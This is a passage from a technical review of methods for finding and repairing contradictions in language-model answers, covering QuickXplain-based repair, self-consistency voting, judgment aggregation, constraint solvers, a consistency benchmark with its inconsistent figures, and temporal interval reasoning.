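SC-Energy had a clearer advantage in locating the wrong statements. The procedure removes each statement in turn, measures the energy of the rest, and discards the statement whose removal lowers the energy most. It repeats this until the set passes. On Set-LConVQA, SC-Energy identified all the wrong statements and no others in 92.3% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the classifier and 73.4% for GPT-4o with a single prompt. GPT-4o found nearly all the wrong statements (98.5% recall) but also selected some sound ones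 (84.6% precision).

### Asking for a repaired set in one prompt

The simplest way to repair a set is to show a model all the claims and ask for the largest group that can all be true together. He and colleagues tested this on sets of about 30 claims. The models usually removed the contradictions, but they also removed many claims that didn't conflict with any others.

Precision here is the share of kept claims that belong to a correct repair, and recall is the share of claims in a correct repair that the model kept. On sets built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.617. A correct repair of an average set keeps 24 of its 28 claims. The model therefore kept about 15 of those 24 and wrongly discarded the other nine.

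Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. He and colleagues tried four alternatives with five models, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, and recall was below precision every time. (The step-by-step prompt tells the model to look for pairs of facts that contradict each other, so it gives no hint that a conflict might involve three.)

Some claims may be missing because of the answer format. The prompt required models to copy the full text of every claim they kept, so a model that stopped early or reworded claims could lose recall without having judged any of them false. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of only 0.574 on VitaminC, but its precision was also low, at 0.654. Returning the whole set unchanged would have given a precision of about 0.86 (24 out of 28), so deleting too many claims probably doesn't fully explain the result. It would be fairer to ask models to list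 the numbers of the claims to remove.

Models also flag too many contradictions when asked to list them. Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick one policy document at a time and asked for every contradiction in it. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but they raised seven or eight false alarms for each one. Deleting a clause after every alarm would remove much of the document.

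### Isolating a minimal conflict

He and colleagues propose an alternative called QXR (Query-eXplain-and-Repair), which asks the judge a series of narrower questions:

1. Ask whether all the claims can be true. If the judge says yes, stop.
2. Find a minimal conflict.
3. Remove a claim that breaks it.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining claims.

For step 2, QXR uses QuickXplain, a method that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among formal constraints. It splits the set of claims into halves. If one half is inconsistent by itself, QuickXplain searches only that half. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must include claims from each. QuickXplain then includes the first half as background in every question to the judge while it works out which claims in the second half the conflict needs. It then uses only those claims as background and searches the first half in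 the same way.

Suppose a story makes these eight claims:

1. Ana's car is blue.
2. Her cousin lives by the sea.
3. Ana left on Monday morning.
4. The drive took three full days.
5. It rained on Monday.
6. Ana brought her dog.
7. She arrived on Tuesday evening of the same week.
8. Her cousin had made soup.

Claims 3, 4 and 7 form the only minimal conflict. The search below follows the steps of a worked example in Rodler's *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020).

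| Query | Claims shown to the judge | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict. |
| 2 | 1–4 | Consistent | It needs something from 5–8. |
| 3 | 1–6 | Consistent | It needs 7 or 8. |
| 4 | 1–7 | Inconsistent | It needs 7, and 8 can go. |
| 5 | 1–4 and 7 | Inconsistent | 5 and 6 can go. |
| 6 | 7 | Consistent | It needs something from 1–4. |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 7 | Consistent | It needs 3 or 4. |
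| 8 | 1, 2, 3 and 7 | Consistent | It needs 4. |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4 and 7 | Consistent | It needs 3. |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 7 | Inconsistent | 1 and 2 can go. |

QXR then removes one of the three claims and uses an eleventh query to confirm that the other seven are consistent. A judge that compares only two claims at a time would make 28 comparisons and find no inconsistency.

For a set this small, an even simpler method works just as well. A tester could remove one claim at a time and put it back only if the rest become consistent without it, which takes eight queries after the first. QuickXplain needs fewer checks on larger sets. According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), it takes at most 2k(log₂(s/k) + 1) checks to find a conflict of k claims among s. For three claims among a thousand, that is at most about 56 checks, while the simpler method takes about a thousand.

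No method can do much better than QuickXplain on small conflicts. Eight claims contain 56 possible groups of three, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities, so finding the conflicting group takes at least six questions in the worst case. He and colleagues prove the general version of this limit and find that QuickXplain comes close to it.

### Choosing which claims to remove

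If no two minimal conflicts share a claim, the smallest repair removes one claim from each. Overlapping conflicts make the choice harder, because removing one claim may resolve several conflicts at once.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems. If we draw each claim as a dot and each contradictory pair as a line between two dots, the smallest repair is the smallest group of dots that touches every line. Finding that group is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

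Any such drawing can be turned into a set of claims. Each dot becomes a claim that a different guest was the only person to use certain rooms. Each line gets its own room, which is included in the claims at both ends of the line. Two claims then contradict each other exactly when a line joins their dots, so a fast method for finding the smallest repair would also solve vertex cover quickly. Conflicts among three or more claims add to the difficulty, and the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of claims.

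QXR uses a shortcut that repeatedly removes the claim involved in the most conflicts found so far, which can remove more claims than necessary. Suppose claim X contradicts A, B and C separately, and each of those three also contradicts one further claim of its own. The shortcut removes X first because it is in three conflicts, then has to remove three more claims, although removing only A, B and C would have been enough. For m known conflicts, the shortcut never removes more than 1 + ln m times the minimum number of claims needed to resolve them.

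However, the shortcut had only one conflict to work with in each round of He and colleagues' experiments. QXR can divide claims into groups, such as one for each person or document, and find a conflict in every inconsistent group before it removes anything, but the experiments put all the claims in a single group. QXR therefore found one conflict at a time and removed one of its claims. If one false claim contradicts three true ones, QXR may remove the true claims one after another. Finding several conflicts first would help, and *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) mentions a later version of QuickXplain that does this in a single pass.

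The number of queries is at most proportional to I × m × k × log N, where I is the number of rounds, m the number of groups, k the size of the largest conflict found, and N the number of claims. With 30 claims in one group and four separate contradictory pairs, the worst case is about 80 queries, compared with 435 for pairwise checking. But each query may contain dozens of claims, so the amount of text shrinks less than the number of queries does.

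If a set is consistent, QXR stops after one question. A judge that raises a false alarm on 1% of questions would therefore flag 1% of consistent sets instead of 98.7%. This assumes the judge is as reliable with 30 claims as with two.

### Results with planted and retrieved conflicts

The VitaminC dataset comes from revisions of Wikipedia articles, and its contradictions often depend on a small factual change. He and colleagues used it to build sets of 24 to 32 claims, each with two to six contradictory pairs. Their other main source was FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They combined its supported claims with refuted claims and the evidence against them, in sets that average 34 claims. Seven models acted as judges.

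| Judge | VitaminC, one prompt (precision / recall) | VitaminC, QXR (precision / recall) | FEVER, one prompt (F1) | FEVER, QXR (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.979 / 0.854 | 0.956 / 0.975 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.956 / 0.877 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 / 0.617 | 0.975 / 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 / 0.574 | 0.985 / 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
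| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 / 0.730 | 0.973 / 0.990 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.956 / 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.955 / 0.603 | 0.968 / 0.978 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

On VitaminC, every judge kept more valid claims with QXR, and Opus 4.6 improved from 0.574 to 0.968. On FEVER, Opus 4.6 scored higher with a single prompt (0.989) than with QXR (0.964). It was the strongest model tested, and newer models may also need less help on sets like these. He and colleagues recommend QXR mainly for sets with a few localized conflicts, when keeping sound claims is important and direct prompting is unreliable.

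Keeping every claim would already give a precision of about 0.86 on VitaminC, so QXR's precision is less impressive than it looks. With Sonnet 4, a precision of 0.938 and a recall of 0.983 imply that an average repaired set kept about 25 claims, including 1.6 that should have been removed, so about 1.6 of the four contradictions remained. The same estimate for the other judges ranges from 0.4 to 1.1. Many of the repaired sets must therefore have remained inconsistent, because QXR stops as soon as the judge fails to detect a problem. With Sonnet 4, the single prompt left only about one contradiction, although it discarded more sound claims.

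The results also leave QXR's main justification untested. He and colleagues motivate the method with conflicts that no pairwise check can find, but every planted conflict in VitaminC is a pair, so a good pairwise judge could in principle find them all. They did not test such a judge because, they argue, pairwise checking cannot guarantee consistency and takes too many queries. The gains on VitaminC show that searching for conflicts preserves more claims than asking for a finished repair, but not that QXR can find larger conflicts. A FEVER conflict can include several sentences of evidence, but He and colleagues don't give separate results for these.

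Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether models could detect conflicts among three documents. In one example, a family always takes a tropical holiday in winter, goes skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. When four models searched larger collections of documents for contradictions, all were worse at detecting these three-way conflicts than contradictory pairs.

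But the labels are doubtful. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the three-document conflicts, and human annotators recognized only 17 of the 40 they examined. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the conflicts are subtle, but some may not be conflicts at all. Even the family could live next to a ski slope. In another example, two documents give identical descriptions of a painter, and the third says that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit, which could well be painting.

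A better test would plant conflicts among two, three, five and ten claims in otherwise consistent sets of the same length. It would derive the conflicts from known constraints, so that the labels are certain, and report the results separately for each conflict size.

He and colleagues also tested QXR on RAMDocs, a collection of questions with conflicting retrieved documents. They divided the documents into 30 passages per question, with ten annotated conflicts. All five judges kept more valid passages with QXR than with a single prompt, and four had a higher F1. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.863, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell slightly from 0.882 to 0.870. With QXR, the open model Qwen2.5 32B kept 99.8% of the valid passages, but its precision rose only from 0.852 to 0.854. A judge that overlooks many conflicts would produce this pattern because it would delete few passages.

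### When the judge makes a mistake

Rodler's proof that QuickXplain finds a minimal conflict assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. The second assumption holds in logic, but a language model may detect a conflict among three claims and miss it when those claims are part of a set of thirty.

Suppose the judge wrongly calls claims 1–7 consistent in query 4 of the search for Ana's conflict. QuickXplain then treats claim 8 as necessary to the conflict and eventually returns claims 3, 4, 7 and 8. If QXR deletes claim 8, about the cousin's soup, the story loses a harmless claim and the conflict remains for the next round.

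If the judge wrongly labels the full set inconsistent but answers every later question correctly, QuickXplain returns all eight claims as one "minimal conflict", and QXR deletes one of them unnecessarily. An unexpectedly large conflict may therefore be a false alarm, although the example of ten guests in nine bedrooms shows that large conflicts can be real. Before deleting anything, a tester can have a person or another model check the returned group, which adds only one check.

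Errors also accumulate over a long search. If 1% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a repair that takes 80 queries has a 55% chance of including at least one wrong answer. He and colleagues asked each question once, with settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so asking the same model again would probably have corrected few mistakes. They suggest using a variety of models as judges.

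They also propose graded verdicts, where the judge would give a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the claims are to be inconsistent, instead of answering yes or no. If the score were close to a threshold, QXR would ask again or give no verdict. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the scores reflected how often the judge is right. When claims translate easily into formal constraints, a solver can guide the repair instead, as in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026).

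### When the minority claim is true

Suppose a bridge's opening year is given as 1931 in three newspaper articles and 1932 in the engineer's log. The smallest repair deletes the log, because the alternative is to delete all three articles. Keeping as many claims as possible works like a majority vote here, even if the date in all three articles came from the same press release. With one conflict per round, QXR might first compare the log with a single article and use an arbitrary tie-breaking rule to choose which one to delete.

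He and colleagues acknowledge that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence, and that an apparent inconsistency may reflect a real disagreement between sources or a difference in their level of detail. They propose giving each claim a weight and minimizing the total weight of the deleted claims. If the log has a weight of 4 and each of the three articles has a weight of 1, deleting the articles removes a weight of 3 and deleting the log removes a weight of 4, so the log stays. But someone has to know that the log is more reliable to set these weights, and they haven't tested weights in an experiment either.

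QXR can return the conflicts it finds, so instead of deleting claims, a writer could report that three articles give 1931 and the engineer's log gives 1932. Those statements are jointly consistent, and they keep the evidence a reader would need to settle the date.

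## Testing answers to many related questions: voting and solvers

A tester can also ask a model related questions, like those about Ana's trip, and check whether the answers can all be true. Developers often ask each question many times and keep the most common reply. This makes many single answers more accurate, but it can also create a contradiction that none of the samples contained. A solver can compare the answers to different questions and choose a compatible set.

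### Voting on one question at a time

Wang and colleagues designed self-consistency voting for questions with short, fixed answers, such as a number. Each model wrote out its reasoning 40 times for each question, and a program picked the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

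Two stories or summaries are rarely identical, so a program can't choose among free-text responses by counting matches. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On the maths problems, this did about as well with eight responses as counting matching answers (90.2% against 90.4%, with the newer model PaLM 2-L). On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions, it raised the share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%. With 16 responses, accuracy on the maths problems fell, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be because models handle long prompts poorly and count imperfectly.

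*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses repeated samples to look for false sentences. The program generates 20 more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. In one of its five versions, a language model checks whether each new response supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the fraction that don't. If 15 of the 20 responses fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75 and is probably invented. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which 27% of the sentences were accurate. The method detected false sentences better than methods based on the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its own words.

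Neither method checks whether the claims within one response fit together, so SelfCheckGPT gives a perfect score to incompatible claims that every sample repeats.

Later studies found that agreement is also a weaker sign of truth than these methods assume. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of 198 hard science problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" when 15 further samples all repeat it, and checks based on disagreement between samples cannot find such errors. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that existing detectors of false statements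 detect consistency rather than correctness.

Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on for the smaller model, and it rose in all ten comparisons. Voting still helped, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the model was usually wrong. The benefit of voting is often small on newer models, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes declines.

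### How voting can create a contradiction

Suppose a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that there was a valid contract (A) and that the defendant broke it (B). We ask a model about A, B and liability in one prompt and sample three sets of answers.

| | A: valid contract? | B: broken? | A and B: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
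| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority answers are jointly inconsistent. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates it with three judges who vote in this pattern.

Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, when the claims include A, B, "A and B" and its negation, no way of combining the answers of two or more people can meet all these conditions:

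- It works for every combination of individual answers, provided each person's answers are complete and logically consistent.
- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It decides each claim only from people's answers to that claim, using the same rule for every claim.
- Its result is always complete and consistent, and includes whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

If every sample is consistent, majority voting on each question separately can accept all the claims in a minimal conflict only when the conflict has at least three claims. When a majority accepts each of two contradictory claims, the majorities must overlap, so at least one sample accepted both and was itself inconsistent. With three claims, three samples can each reject a different one, so every claim gets two thirds of the votes.

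A stricter threshold avoids the contradiction but leaves questions unanswered. If every sample is consistent, the k claims in a minimal conflict cannot all have more than a 1 − 1/k share of the votes, as with probabilities. Requiring more than two thirds therefore rules out conflicts among three claims. In the court example, each majority is exactly two thirds, so this rule would settle none of the three questions. Because conflicts can be of any size, no threshold short of unanimity rules out all of them.

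A tester can instead vote on whole sets of answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe two such rules. One picks the set that the most people submitted. The other picks, of all consistent sets, the one with the smallest total distance from what people submitted. Both rules end in a three-way tie in the court example. Each of the three samples gave a different set, and if distance is the number of answers that differ, each of those sets has a total distance of 4, while "no" to all three questions has a total of 5. More samples might break the tie, but neither rule works if the tester asks each question in a separate conversation, because the answers then don't come in sets.

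Numerical answers have the same problem. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but €106,000 × 26 million is only €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

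### Choosing the best compatible answers

A solver can enforce the rules that connect the answers. A weighted MaxSAT solver takes a list of constraints, each with a penalty for breaking it, and finds the combination of true and false values with the lowest total penalty. The model's answers can be constraints too, with the model's confidence in each answer as the penalty for changing it.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied this to yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. They supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". In one case, the question-answering model Macaw answered yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", which broke a rule. The solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate" because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree".

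Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. The solver raised consistency from about 73% to about 95%, and the F1 score for identifying true statements from 69.3% to 85.8%. Without the solver, Macaw labeled about 98% of the true statements as true, but it also labeled many false ones as true, including "a poodle is a bathroom", so there were many errors to detect using the rules.

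The gain in accuracy may overstate what a solver can do elsewhere, because the answer key came partly from the same rules the solver used. People labelled some of the facts, and a program derived the rest from the rules. When an answer broke a rule, the answer key was therefore likely to agree with the rule.

Few subjects have a ready-made list of rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which uses a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD can also choose between several candidate answers. In one example, a model's top-ranked answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the second-ranked answer,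 Kabul.

On the animal and plant questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the same Macaw model from 83.1% to 91.4%. Mitchell and colleagues used a different set-up, so the starting score also differed. When they replaced the estimated relations with the hand-written rules, consistency rose from 92.0% to 93.4%, but the F1 score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

ConCoRD also compares only two answers at a time. It would accept "yes, yes, no" in the court example because no two of those answers contradict each other.

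#### When the most confident answer is false

Suppose a model gives the three incompatible answers about Ana's trip: she left on Monday morning (confidence 0.9), she drove for three full days (0.8), and she arrived on Tuesday evening (0.6). The solver must reject at least one of them.

| Answer rejected | Penalty | Confidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 0.9 | 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 |
| Duration | 0.8 | 1.5 |
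| Arrival | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The solver rejects the arrival. If that was the only wrong answer, all three judgements are now correct. But suppose Ana left on Saturday evening, so the most confident answer is false and the other two are true. The solver then keeps the false departure and rejects the true arrival. The repair makes the set consistent but reduces the number of correct answers from two to one.

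This can happen often even if the confidences are reasonable. They add up to 2.3, which is above the limit of 2 for three incompatible claims, so at least one of them is too high. If we treat the answers as independent and then rule out the case where all three are true, the chance that only the arrival is wrong is

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.288 ÷ 0.568 ≈ 51%.

The solver chooses the most likely single repair, but that repair is exactly right only about half the time. The chance that the departure is wrong is 0.1 ÷ 0.568, or about 18%.

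The result also depends on how a program combines the confidences. BeliefBank adds penalties, so two answers at 0.6 can outweigh one at 0.9. Kassner and colleagues found that the solver reversed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats. ConCoRD multiplies odds instead. An answer at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and two answers at 0.6 have combined odds of 2.25 to 1, so the two could not overturn the answer at 0.9.

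Neither formula helps if confidence is a poor guide to truth. Althoubi found that when a Qwen3 model assigned a higher probability to its answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning switched off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning switched on. A solver that used the probabilities from reasoning mode as weights would tend to keep the wrong answers.

### A benchmark of 390 case files

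In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan test whether models can answer several questions about one set of facts without contradicting themselves. Each of their 390 case files states facts and rules, for example about a meeting schedule or who may enter a building. Of these, 120 are about relations between things, 100 are about time, 80 are about policies, and 90 leave out some of the information needed. They call a group of related questions about a file a bundle. For each question, the model must say whether the file proves a statement ("entailed"), disproves it ("contradicted") or leaves it open ("unknown").

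Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and translates its answer into a formal commitment. "Entailed" becomes the statement, "contradicted" becomes its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. A solver checks whether the new commitment is compatible with the case file and the earlier answers.
3. If it isn't, the solver returns a conflicting core, which is a group of commitments that cannot all hold given the case file.
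4. The model sees the core and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment or withdraw an earlier answer. The program prefers repairs that leave earlier answers alone.
5. If two attempts fail, the program drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

Suppose a model answers that two meetings can overlap and later answers that the room never exceeds its capacity. If the case file implies that an overlap would overfill the room, the solver finds the conflict, and the model can change its first answer to "unknown".

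Salla and colleagues use four measures for whole bundles. Take a bundle of five questions that becomes inconsistent at the fourth answer and that changing one answer would fix:

- **Share of consistent bundles** (SetConsRate) counts the bundles whose answers are compatible with one another and with the case file at the end. This bundle counts as 0.
- **Prefix consistency** (AUC-PrefixCons) is the share of steps at which all the answers so far are compatible. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.
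- **Contradiction density** is the share of steps at which a consistent set becomes inconsistent. Here it is 1 out of 5, or 0.2.
- **Revision cost** is the number of commitments that a minimal repair has to change. Here it is 1.

The table shows the share of consistent bundles for the five models that Salla and colleagues tested with every method. The vote used 20 samples per question.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Voting | Solver check | Check and repair |
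|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.52** | **0.56** | **0.59** | **0.84** | **0.91** |

The paper's headline rise from 0.56 to 0.94 is for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five. The other measures, averaged over the same models, show what each method costs:

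| Method | Accuracy per question | Revision cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.77 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Written reasoning | 0.81 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Voting | 0.83 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Solver check | 0.79 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Check and repair | 0.82 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Voting produced the most accurate individual answers, but about four in ten bundles were still inconsistent. Most of the solver method's improvement came from the check, which by itself raised the average from 0.52 to 0.84. Retrying without giving the model the conflicting core raised the average to 0.88, and retrying with the core raised it to 0.91.

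Salla and colleagues also describe a way to combine voting with a solver, but they report no results for it. The program samples several answers to each question, discards any that conflict with the answers already accepted, and votes among the rest. This guarantees a consistent set as long as at least one sample remains for every question, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. In the court example, if the program starts with A and B, it accepts both and must then find the defendant liable, although two of the three samples for that question are "no". If it starts with liability, it accepts "no", then accepts A and has to reject B.

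### Problems with the benchmark's figures

The repair method directly targets what the main score measures. It extracts commitments, runs a solver and changes answers until the solver finds no conflict. The score uses the same kind of extraction and check, so if the extraction misses a commitment, neither the repair loop nor the score detects the contradiction. Salla and colleagues checked a sample by hand and put extraction accuracy at about 93%, but they give the sample size as 100 cases in their text and 160 in their table.

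A model could also get a perfect consistency score by answering "unknown" every time, because "unknown" creates no commitment. Measuring accuracy guards against this, and accuracy was slightly higher with check and repair than with direct answers. Salla and colleagues also report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. But this is difficult to reconcile with the solver check, which resolves conflicts by changing answers to "unknown". In the results that include this share, the check made another 30% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles consistent. At least one answer in each of those bundles must have changed, so with about five questions per bundle, the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six percentage points, but it rose by only one, from 18% to 19%.

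The same fallback should make every bundle consistent, because dropping the latest commitment restores a set that had already passed. But 16% of bundles remained inconsistent after the solver check, and Salla and colleagues don't explain why.

Other details don't match either:

- **Labels.** The paper says that solvers verified all the labels, but it describes such a check for only 50 of the 390 case files. The solver agreed with the human labels in all 50. For the other 340, Salla and colleagues relied on agreement among three annotators.
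- **Size.** The paper gives a total of 2,450 "bundles". These are probably questions, because 2,450 ÷ 390 is about 6.3 per case file and the text says that each file has five to eight. But the paper also gives an average of 5.1 questions per bundle, which would make only about 2,000 questions if each file has one bundle.
- **Test set.** A tenth of the case files, or 39, were for testing. No whole number of consistent bundles out of 39 rounds to 0.94, so it is unclear how many bundles the main result covers.
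- **Baselines.** DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without the solver is 0.80 in one table and 0.68 in another, and its share of consistent bundles is 0.56 in one and 0.62 in the other. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

The large gap between voting and solver checks is still plausible, because only the solver compares answers to different questions, but the exact figures are less reliable. A stronger test would score the final answers with formulas written and checked in advance, and would report accuracy separately for the questions to which the model gave a definite answer.

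### Other tests with related questions

Several other 2026 benchmarks found many contradictions between answers. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* presents 3,200 sets of questions with labels certified by the Z3 solver. Models answer questions about the premises and the conclusion separately, and fail when they accept all the premises but deny what follows from them. Seven models failed in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of logic and the number of steps. Reminding a model of the premises before asking about the conclusion was one of two remedies that roughly halved the failures of the best models.

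*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that GPT-4.1, the most consistent of 18 models, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the question sets. Some or all of this gap may result from the number of questions in each set. The sets average 3.9 questions, and a model with 83% accuracy and independent errors would answer every question in a set of that size correctly about 49% of the time. If a set passes only when every answer is correct, the 46.7% score adds little information beyond the accuracy on single questions. A benchmark therefore has to distinguish sets with wrong answers from sets with contradictory answers, since wrong answers can be consistent with one another.

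*LogicVault* uses nearly the same method as Salla and colleagues. Z3 checks each new answer, and the model receives any claims that conflict. *LogicVault* reports 78% fewer contradictions across six models.

The way a tester asks the questions also affects how often a model contradicts itself. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam gave four models 120 pairs of related questions. Contradictions were about twice as common when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the request for written reasoning changed between the two questions. Testers measuring how well a model's answers fit together should therefore keep these settings fixed and vary them only in a separate test.

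## Checking timelines

Claims about time are easier to check than most, because dates, durations and words such as "before" all limit the gap between two moments. Once someone has written down these limits, a program can decide exactly whether they can all be true at once. Extracting the limits from a story is harder, and language models still make many mistakes when they do it.

### Turning a story into limits on time

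The check has four steps:

1. List the events and give each one a start point and an end point.
2. Choose a zero point, such as midnight at the start of Monday, so that every date becomes a gap from it.
3. Write each date, duration and order word as a limit on the gap between two points.
4. Look for a loop of limits that adds up to less than zero.

Suppose Ana left on Monday at 08:00, drove for at least 72 hours and arrived on Tuesday at 20:00. Let Z be midnight at the start of Monday, D her departure time and A her arrival time, all in hours.

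| Claim | Limit |
|---|---|
| She arrived no later than Tuesday 20:00. | A − Z ≤ 44 |
| The drive took at least 72 hours. | D − A ≤ −72 |
| She left no earlier than Monday 08:00. | Z − D ≤ −8 |

If we add the three lines, everything on the left cancels and we get 0 ≤ −36, which is false. The story is 36 hours short. (The exact times also mean that she left no later than 08:00 and arrived no earlier than 20:00, but the conflict doesn't need those limits.)

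In *Temporal constraint networks*, Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) call this a simple temporal problem. They draw each time point as a dot and each limit Y − X ≤ c as an arrow from X to Y with length c. The limits can all hold together if and only if no loop of arrows has a negative total length. A negative loop always produces an impossible sum like Ana's. If there is no negative loop, setting each point's time to the length of the shortest route to it from the zero point satisfies every limit. Standard shortest-route programs compute these times quickly, even for long stories.

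A negative loop also shows which claims conflict. If each claim limits the gap between only one pair of points, and the loop passes through no point twice, the claims on it form a minimal conflict. For example, if a story says that each of ten events happened before the next, and that the tenth happened before the first, removing any one of these ten claims resolves the contradiction.

### Vague dates, "about three days" and time zones

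Most stories don't give exact times, so a tester replaces each vague expression with a range. "Monday morning" might mean 06:00 to 12:00, and "Tuesday evening" 18:00 to midnight. Ana then has at most 42 hours between the two. If "about three days" means 60 to 84 hours, she is still at least 18 hours short.

The lower end of that range matters most here. Someone who leaves on Monday at 08:00 and arrives on Wednesday at 20:00 has travelled for 60 hours, which many people would call three days. A range of 70 to 74 hours would wrongly reject their account, while one that starts at 40 hours would accept Ana's. The tester should therefore report the ranges along with the verdict.

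The tester also treats time zones as limits. If both time zones are known, the tester converts the times to one of them, and otherwise widens the range of possible arrival times. Local clocks differ by at most 26 hours, so unknown time zones could not account for Ana's missing 36 hours if the other times are exact.

### Thirteen ways to relate two events

Many stories contain hardly any dates, and the reader learns only that one event happened during another. James Allen's *Maintaining knowledge about temporal intervals* (1983) describes a system for such claims that treats each event as an interval with a start and a later end. Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two intervals.

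| A's relation to B | Meaning | B's relation to A (converse) |
|---|---|---|
| before | A ends, and B starts after a gap | after |
| meets | A ends exactly when B starts | met by |
| overlaps | A starts first and ends partway through B | overlapped by |
| starts | Both start together and A ends first | started by |
| during | A starts after B starts and ends before B ends | contains |
| finishes | Both end together and A starts later | finished by |
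| equals | Both start together and end together | equals |

The converse column provides a test that needs no answer key. The tester asks for the relation of A to B and, separately, the relation of B to A. If a model answers that a phone call came before a party and that the party contained the phone call, at least one answer is wrong.

Composition combines two relations to limit what a third can be. Suppose a phone call (A) overlaps a rain shower (B), and the shower falls during a party (C).

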